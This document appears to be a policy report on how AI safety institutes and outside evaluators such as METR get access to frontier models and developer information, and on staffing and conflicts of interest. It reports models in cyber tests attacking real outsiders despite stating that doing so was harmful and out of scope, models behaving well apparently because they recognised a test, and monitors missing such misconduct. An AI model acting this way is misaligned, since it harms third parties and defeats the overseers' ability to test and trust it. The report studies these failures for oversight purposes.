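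A legal right to test can also be weaker than it looks. One proposed framework would require a CAISSI evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that CAISSI could not stop a launch and that a developer could go ahead if CAISSI missed its deadline. The requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISSI had the staff and tools to keep up. The FAA's Boeing office had the same problem, even with much stronger powers.

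In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, UK AISI still relies on developers' goodwill to test their models.

### Is voluntary access faster and deeper?

Supporters of the voluntary approach make a serious argument that a voluntary scheme available now is worth more than a mandatory one that arrives years late (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The dates support this. The institutes ran their first joint test within a year of the Bletchley summit, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not use its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026.

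It is also plausible that voluntary cooperation gives testers deeper access than legal orders would. A company under legal orders has reason to hand over only what the law lists. Boeing sent its regulator only summaries, even though the regulator had full legal powers. A company that wants the testers' findings may switch off its safeguards and have its engineers explain why a test failed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, which gives developers a reason to keep inviting it.

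Companies moved at different speeds under the voluntary system, and some held back for months after the Bletchley summit. CAISI had agreements with only two developers until 2026, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the executive order leaves gaps if a major developer stays out or the review is too short. The companies with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer, and an institute that relies on invitations may never learn which companies those are.

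A government can use both cooperation and compulsion, though supporters tend to compare them as if it had to choose. In aviation, manufacturers cooperate with the FAA every day, knowing that it can withhold a certificate. A British law could work similarly, leaving the present arrangements alone and letting the institute demand a model only when a developer refused to provide it. Testers would lose little goodwill if they seldom used the power.

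Such a law would not have settled the September dispute by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to either refuse a White House request or pay a British fine, and after the June directive they might well have paid the fine. But the law would have given them a legal reason to resist the request, and given British ministers leverage in negotiations.

Voluntary access was easiest to defend in 2023 and 2024, when no government had a working legal alternative and testers were still learning what to ask for. It is harder to defend now that UK AISI has missed major launches because of a request that had no legal force.

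### Who gained control after 2023

Since the Bletchley summit, the institutes' access to models has become broader and more formal. A general pledge led to written agreements between CAISI and five developers, and UK AISI has begun testing some of the strongest models with important safeguards off. Judged by the number of companies taking part, the institutes depend less on any one developer than they did.

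The institutes' access to models has become less secure, though, and in Britain this is mostly because of the US government. UK AISI needed a developer's consent to test a model in 2023, and by late 2026 it also needed the White House not to object. The US government gained influence over developers in the same period, but the White House and the security agencies hold more of it than CAISI does. The public is also told less about testing. The institutes published a report on their first joint test in 2024, but in 2026 the US government would not publish the rules for its newest testing scheme.

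The FAA came to depend on the company it oversaw. The AI institutes have moved more toward relying on the US executive branch for access to models than toward relying on developers. The executive branch can grant or block that access for reasons that have little to do with safety testing.

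## Tests run by developers and information only they hold

A safety test requires access to a model, but someone must also choose the tasks, run them, interpret the results and decide how much to publish. A developer controls all of these steps when it tests its own model, and keeps control of some when an institute does the testing.

### How a test becomes a safety finding

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well new models could break into a computer network on their own. Its testers told each model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, called a cyber range. UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 records 122 runs across seven models and two ranges.

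A model that fails such a task may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Much of the work therefore goes into drawing out the model's full ability, which testers call elicitation. To do this, UK AISI ran these tests with open internet access and the classifiers off. The developers allowed this because they treat the institute as a trusted testing partner.

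The testers then have to interpret the results. Suppose a model gets into the network in three runs out of ten. How much that matters depends on how closely the range resembles a real company's network and how many attempts a real attacker could make, so two honest teams could disagree about the same ten runs.

In a developer-run evaluation, the company makes all of these judgements. This has advantages, because the company can begin testing long before any outsider has the model, and its staff know how they trained it. But the company also decides which worrying results to follow up, and a bad result could delay its own product. When UK AISI runs a test, the institute picks the task and writes the report, but the developer still sets the terms of access and alone holds much of the information that would explain the result.

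The public record on Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows how little the two kinds of testing can overlap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in July and again in the investigation that followed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes that investigation.

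| | Anthropic's risk report | UK AISI's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic was using only internally | Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Mythos 5 |
| Main question on behaviour | Could a model that pursues the wrong goals cause a catastrophe? | Will a model attack outsiders in order to finish a hard cyber task? |
| Training | An argument based partly on how Anthropic trained the models | No details of the training |
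| Safeguards | Monitoring, isolated test environments and code review inside the company | Behaviour with the cyber classifiers off |
| Result | An overall judgement that catastrophic risk was low | Rates of particular kinds of behaviour |

UK AISI can't confirm or refute Anthropic's overall judgement from its own results, because much of that judgement rests on training methods and internal monitoring that the institute did not examine. An institute also can't ask to test an internal model unless the company mentions it. Anthropic considered one such model, Model 2, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

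Anthropic's report lists among its weak points that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may be better at concealing their abilities than its tests suggest. The company also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review. These admissions help outsiders know what to ask, but outsiders still rely on the company for most of the answers.

### What testers need from the company

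Testers depend more on context from the company when they ask what a model *will* do than when they ask what it *can* do. Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developer intends, including when it has a chance to misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls testing alignment "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing capability. A model that completes a cyber attack has shown that it can, but a model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it has recognised the test.

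One way to check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Ordinary customers often see only a summary, but Järviniemi and colleagues had the full text for every model they analysed. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out no attacks in their reconstruction of the July test, apparently a clear improvement on earlier Anthropic models. But its reasoning mentioned more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, and models that noticed this generally did not attack. The team concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement, which a tester who saw only the model's actions would have had no reason to suspect.

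OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of this part of the study. With full access to the model's reasoning, they could tell that the result was unusable, but they still couldn't salvage the experiment.

Training details would also help institutes interpret test scores. If a developer had trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled an institute's test, a good score might be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Only the developer knows whether it did so. Developers do not tell UK AISI's staff how they train their leading models, and this limited the July investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5's alignment training worked better when the model answered direct questions than when it pursued long, difficult tasks, but wrote that checking this would "require detailed information about the training process".

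There are partial exceptions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined models including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, though a snapshot does not come with an account of how the model was trained. The fullest known disclosure of training information to an outside evaluator went to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a private non-profit, rather than to either government institute.

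Developers also know about failures that happened out of public view. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. An outside partner had built those tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The disclosure came two days after UK AISI discovered its own incident. If the institute had known of these cases earlier, it would have had a strong reason to reconsider giving models internet access.

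Developers do not always know the full extent of their own incidents either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic was gathering records METR had requested when it found a set of transcripts the scan had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

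### One incident and two analyses

UK AISI's own incident shows unusually clearly what an institute and a developer can each find out. In July, models it was testing took unsanctioned actions against outsiders, and the institute found no resulting harm. It accepted part of the blame because it had no monitoring designed to follow the tests as they ran and had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

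On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. They had discussed their findings and agreed that a small group on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. The transcripts came from UK AISI's systems, so in this case the developer needed information that the institute held.

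UK AISI used its transcripts to replay the decision. A model working on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before its most serious action and added as many as 16 hints or explicit statements that the model's target was a real person outside the test. In some trials they then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, and in others they stopped and asked it about the target.

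After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in conditions where they had said an attack would do harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. When they asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

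An institute is well placed to make this comparison. UK AISI could run competing companies' models through the same scenario with their classifiers off and read each model's reasoning. No developer can count on having that much access to a rival's model.

Anthropic knew how it had trained Mythos 5 and how its own monitoring worked, and it had records of the model's behaviour in other settings. After an earlier incident, the company had concluded that its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. UK AISI cited that finding to explain why the problem mattered beyond its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and examines all nine transcripts.

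The analyses agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer models behaved much better, but they differ on why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious only because they recognised a test.

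Anthropic holds the training records that could help settle this, but it has a commercial interest in the answer that credits its training. UK AISI, which has no such interest, lacks those records. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which could narrow the disagreement if METR also learns enough about the training. For now, a government that wants to know whether the newer models are safer or just better at spotting tests can't ask a neutral party that has seen all the evidence.

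### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has checked a developer's claims about itself more extensively than any other outside body, and it publishes the terms of this work. In October and November 2026, it released work on Anthropic under two quite different arrangements.

The October review examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing. METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

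METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. The reviewers attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

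The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues judged the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated one of the main safeguards, even though the overall conclusion might well be correct. This is a serious problem for any institute that reviews developers' reports instead of the evidence behind them.

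For the November assessment, METR worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research leaves less time to test each model and prepare for the next. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

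The material included figures on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. METR also saw how much computing power went to each area and the test scores of unreleased Anthropic models. METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

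METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the speed-up were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main public evidence was an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. Progress on that index had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods of analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

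Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have claimed that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump with the first Mythos model. In his view, including unreleased internal models made that claim untenable. An institute that tests only what a company offers it would have been working from the weaker data on public models.

The public can't fully follow METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.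 It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so people who saw all of it might still have disagreed.

A companion review shows how much the wording of a public report can hide. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

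The public sentence was defensible, but a minister reading it would probably have pictured a number well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

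METR had already disagreed with Anthropic over an earlier report, from February 2026. METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, explaining how they differed.

METR's position in these reviews resembles the FAA's when it read Boeing's safety analyses, but METR had importantly better access to information. Boeing kept the key assumptions about MCAS in internal papers that the FAA never received, whereas METR read the private estimates and could tell the public that they differed from the published ones. But METR has no authority over Anthropic's releases. If it finds an argument inadequate, it can publish that opinion and hope the company or a government acts on it.

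### Tests that industry builds

Institutes also use tests and tools that companies have built. Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, made a chemistry benchmark with CAISSI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so its designers decide which abilities it measures and how hard the questions are. In chemistry, they also decide how close the questions come to weapons work.

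It makes sense to share this work, because an institute may not employ the specialists needed to write hard chemistry questions, and a common benchmark lets several testers compare results. But Scale has commercial ties to the companies whose models the benchmark would measure. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025. CAISSI therefore has reason to write some questions itself, keep those secret from every developer, and check whether models do equally well on them and on the shared questions, although Scale's ties do not make the shared questions unreliable.

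Tools can create a similar reliance, though less obviously. For its replay of the July incident, UK AISI used its own internal version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. The institute could inspect and change the tool, so this dependence is mild. Still, if models can easily recognise a widely used tool's simulations, every tester who relies on it may overestimate how well those models behave.

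A test can also be unsound when an outside company builds it. The four Anthropic incidents all happened in evaluations from the same partner, which told the models that they had no internet access when they did. UK AISI made different mistakes in its own tests, including instructions that ruled out using the network that the intended solution required. Someone other than the test's builder needs to be able to examine the set-up.

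### Secure access and the companies' objections

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has worked on how outside testers could get deeper access to models securely. Existing arrangements show some of what is possible. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff close to the same access to its internal systems as an employee. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that the move had raised questions about independent oversight. Akinai (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Internal Access*, a report in Japanese, adds that the arrangement covers six people, who use company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

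Evaluators who work on the company's own equipment can study sensitive material without taking copies away, which reduces the chance of leaks. The two-tier arrangement for the incident transcripts also limits this risk by letting only a few people see everything. An institute could combine the two approaches by sending a small team to work inside the company while the rest of its staff used redacted material.

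Developers have two main objections, of unequal strength. One is security, because each additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods gives thieves another possible way to steal them. UK AISI's July incident weakened the institute's case, since its security team learned of the problem only after spotting unusual data leaving a testing system. But Anthropic's own tests went wrong too, and the company has since let METR's staff into its internal systems. The risk justifies strict controls, but it is a poor reason to refuse a government body access altogether.

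The other objection, that disclosure would help competitors, applies mainly to publication. A detailed public account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help other companies do the same, which would work against the aim of reducing risk. The objection is much weaker when the material is shown in confidence to people who do not build models.

This distinction is now central to a dispute in Parliament. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White called the redacted material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's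 work".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have grounds to keep the material from the public, but argued that this did not prevent the company from informing a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

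Byrne has the stronger argument, although a committee of politicians may not be the safest group to trust with a developer's research secrets. UK AISI could be a more suitable reader because its staff have the technical background to judge the evidence. They could tell the committee whether the redacted parts support METR's conclusions without revealing those parts. In the letter, White praised Anthropic's partnership with the institute but did not say whether anyone there had seen the full assessment. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, so that access would not depend on the company's consent.

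### From capability tests to inside knowledge

In 2023 outsiders could check almost nothing that developers wrote about their own models, but they can now check much more. UK AISI ran its first joint test in 2024 and has since read the full reasoning of eight models from two competing companies. METR's access has grown faster. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it read redacted and unredacted drafts of one company's report. By early 2026 it was running a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That autumn it had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks.

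The FAA came to mainly review work that Boeing had done, but the institutes have not taken on that role with AI developers. UK AISI still designs and runs its own tests. After the July incident, it built 100 new simulated scenarios instead of relying on Anthropic's explanation.

The information that such tests can't provide has become more important. In 2023 the questions were mostly about what models could do, and an institute with a model, enough time and good specialists could answer many of them on its own. Governments now also need to know whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it has detected a test, how well a company monitors the models it uses internally, and how much those models are speeding up the development of the next generation. Developers hold the evidence on all three questions.

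So far METR, a private evaluator, has had the best access to the information that only developers hold, and it got that access by invitation. In September 2026, while METR's staff were working inside Anthropic, the company declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The institute can do more with a model than it could in 2023, but its own tests now provide a smaller share of what ministers need to know.

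## Staff, secondments and the institutes' own expertise

An institute also needs staff who can tell when a developer's explanation is flawed, and many people with that skill learned it while working for a developer. Critics often call any such tie a "revolving door", a phrase that covers four kinds of tie. In each, a company has a different kind of influence over a person's work.

| Link | Who pays the person | What may still tie them to the developer |
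|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a developer | Usually the developer | Salary, promotion and a job to return to |
| Recruitment of former developer staff | The institute | Friendships, shared assumptions and any shares they kept |
| Departure to a developer | The institute, until they leave | The prospect of a better-paid job |
| Financial interest | The institute | The value of an investment |
| *For comparison:* ODA unit member | The manufacturer | Salary, promotion and the rest of a career |

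A unit member is most like someone on secondment, a temporary posting in which a person works for one body while still employed by another. Boeing pays its unit members while they make findings for the FAA, and they will still work for Boeing when the project ends. OpenAI, by contrast, can't cut the pay of a former employee who now works for UK AISI, or pass them over for promotion.

### Secondments are poorly documented

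The known ties between the institutes and developers come from hiring, not secondment. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff have experience from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, and mentions nobody on loan from a developer. But it names only its leaders, so its description doesn't show whether anyone below them is on a temporary posting.

American law makes such postings difficult. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the main statute on temporary exchanges with the federal government, covers state governments, universities and some non-profits, but not commercial companies. Another law generally bars outside employers from paying federal officials for their government work. The European Commission, which runs the EU AI Office, takes its seconded experts mainly from national administrations, so a posting from a developer is unlikely there too. Such a posting could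 still have happened in either place.

Companies can still pay for government expertise in other ways. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert who described government posts that have no public funding or require an outside body to pay for them. Companies can fund these posts, and some have helped to fund technical advisers in Congress.

Government staff can also have less direct links to developers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff. He and those staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. This happened before the US institute existed, and no developer lent anybody to the government. Still, a rule that covered only developers'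 own employees would miss an arrangement like this.

### Recruits from developers and Hogarth's shares

Several of UK AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team and left in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Since August 2025 Leung has also been the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting the week between Downing Street and the institute. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

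Other senior staff have different backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. So an institute can train some of its own experts, at least in getting past models' safeguards.

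The best-documented financial conflict involves Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair in June 2023, when the institute was still a taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four holdings directly within the taskforce's remit: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, as well as his shares in Faculty, which officials had judged to be outside the remit. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

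The department and Hogarth calculated the sale price as of June 2023, whenever the sale took place, so Hogarth could not profit from any rise in the companies' value after taking the job. This mattered a great deal in Anthropic's case, because the Star put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

Hogarth also agreed not to pass on confidential information, and to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. The agreement let him remain a partner at Plural, an investment firm, while taking no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's remit. The agreement therefore relies on him to keep the two jobs separate, but it removes his most obvious reason to go easy on Anthropic.

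### Three leaders at CAISI in four months

In the United States, Collin Burns appears to have lost the directorship of CAISI because he had worked for a developer. The Commerce Department chose Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, for the post in April 2026. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over ties to Anthropic. Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* summarises a similar Washington Post account, in which the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal battle with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

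A Commerce Department official gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being brought on board. In each account Burns was out almost at once, and the official's version does not rule out the motive that the newspapers reported.

Burns had a real conflict of interest, having joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A CAISI director who had to stand aside whenever Anthropic submitted a model would have missed some of the centre's most important work. The agency could have authorised Burns to take part or handed those tests to a deputy. The administration removed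 Burns instead, which resolved this one conflict but probably discouraged others with similar experience from applying.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

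It had still not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. CAISI had also lost other staff, and former officials said the White House had asked CAISI to report to it informally.

### Rules on conflicts and later employment

The ordinary public service rules on conflicts of interest apply to institute staff, and they are much stricter about financial interests staff already have than about jobs they might want. In the United States, a criminal statute bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect their financial interests, so an official with shares in a developer must normally sell them or stay out of decisions about the company. In Britain, the code of conduct for board members of public bodies requires them to declare private interests that could conflict with their duties, including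 those of close family.

Limits on later employment are looser:

- **United States.** Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial personal part. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. Neither rule stops a tester from joining a developer.
- **United Kingdom.** The Business Appointment Rules can apply for up to two years after a civil servant leaves. Depending on rank and past dealings with the new employer, the person may need permission, and the department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.
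- **European Union.** Commission staff must report any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid it or attach conditions if it relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests.

Officials also have to understand an industry to apply these rules well. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that conflict reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because government ethics offices didn't know the companies or the variety of jobs in them.

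A dispute in Britain shows that recusal, or standing aside from particular decisions, may not be enough to manage every conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the prime minister's AI adviser, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever judge a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

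Clifford's case concerns ARIA, not UK AISI, but conflicts of interest matter more at a testing institute because only a handful of companies make the strongest models. Someone with a stake in one of them would have to recuse themselves from a large share of the institute's decisions. Hogarth's agreement addressed this by requiring him to sell shares, and used recusal only for his remaining interests.

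None of these measures removes the temptation of a future job, because a tester who has sold every share can still hope to join Anthropic in two years.

### What the institutes can afford

UK AISI gets £66 million a year and has priority access to government computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, so it doesn't need to ask developers for computing power for its research. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about 50 people at the top of UK AISI's ordinary pay scale.

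That scale has a maximum of £145,000 a year (about $195,000) for everyone below the senior leaders. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, so some of them may be able to earn at least ten times as much at a developer. Some people call the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

Aviation regulators face less competition for staff than AI institutes do. The average American aircraft engineer earned roughly $113,000 to $128,000, according to pay data from 2024, compared with $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer. These averages leave out most of the difference, because leading developers offer far more to the researchers an institute most wants.

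UK AISI has at least 100 technical staff, at least four times as many as the 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office, the part of the FAA that mattered most in the MAX case. But UK AISI spreads its staff across several developers and a research programme. The Boeing office also had the support of the FAA's much larger certification service, and CAISSI has nothing comparable.

### How many people would a public tester need?

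*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, is the fullest attempt to answer this. It compares audits in nine industries, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It uses "audit" broadly, to include testing a model.

The paper derives a three-step method from these cases. A government first asks how critical an audit is, which depends mainly on the size and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Next, it asks who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Finally, it picks the auditor whose strengths suit the audit. If an audit is critical, the auditor should be a public body or an expert appointed by one. A company should choose its own auditor only when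 the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle simpler benchmarks and reviews of a company's management and security.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) estimates that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff to evaluate advanced AI if AI turned out to be as critical as aviation or nuclear power. The preprint's appendices count 1,822 FAA staff as doing comparable work and divide that number by $63 billion of industry revenue, which gives about 29 people per billion dollars. The same calculation for medical devices gives about 6.5. For an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, the aviation ratio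 implies about 720 people and the medical one about 160.

These figures are rough, as the paper acknowledges. Its researchers reached 1,822 by assuming that the FAA divides its staff equally among the duties listed in its workforce plan. Revenue is also a poor guide to how many models need testing. The paper records who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whether the auditing works. It counts aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, even though the FAA delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers.

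A second estimate in the appendices, built up from individual tests, may be more useful to an institute. If AI proved highly critical, having experts try to draw dangerous abilities out of one new model could take 10 to 100 people for a month. For the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September 2026, this one kind of test would have taken 30 to 300 people for a month. UK AISI might manage the low end if it dropped most of its other work, but CAISSI almost certainly could not.

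An institute with too few staff has to either test only some models or, like the FAA's Boeing office, leave more of the work to the companies.

### Does industry experience help or compromise an institute?

Wei and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence on how industry influences AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts, mostly from American government, universities and civil society, with a few from Europe. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered a list of ways companies might sway officials.

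They mentioned these most often:

- setting the agenda, for instance by deciding which risks officials discuss (15 of 17 interviews)
- lobbying and other direct advocacy (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- controlling what information reaches officials (9)
- the status of industry experts and executives (7)
- influence over the media (7)

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Some saw no major problem yet with the revolving door, while others expected one once binding rules made former officials more valuable to companies. The sample was small and not random, and the study was more about lawmaking than testing. It can show which kinds of influence experts noticed in early 2024, but not how much each kind affected decisions.

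Status is the channel most relevant to recruitment. One interviewee described industry figures who dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that the people who build AI understand it too well to be afraid of it. An institute that hired only from developers might absorb that attitude. But people who have worked for developers are hard to dismiss this way, so an institute that employs some can contradict a company with more authority.

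Past employment is a weak guide to a person's opinions. Another interviewee recalled asking a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. None of the interviewees suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars believe financial regulators did with banks.

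Expert staff can also reject a company's claims, as a case from June 2026 shows. While government restrictions kept two of its models offline, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the underlying problem. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and Anthropic made further fixes. The models returned on 1 July. CAISI's director at the time was Fall, whose published career included no job at a developer. A technical team therefore does not need a former insider in charge to do this. It helped that the government was keeping the models offline until officials were satisfied.

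Career incentives are harder to assess because they can work in either direction. A tester who wants a job at OpenAI might soften a finding, or might try to impress the company by finding serious flaws in its best model. The risk of softening is greatest in work that depends most on judgement, such as deciding whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Testers are unlikely to build a reputation by writing that a company's evidence falls short, and the people who wrote the argument may later interview them for a job.

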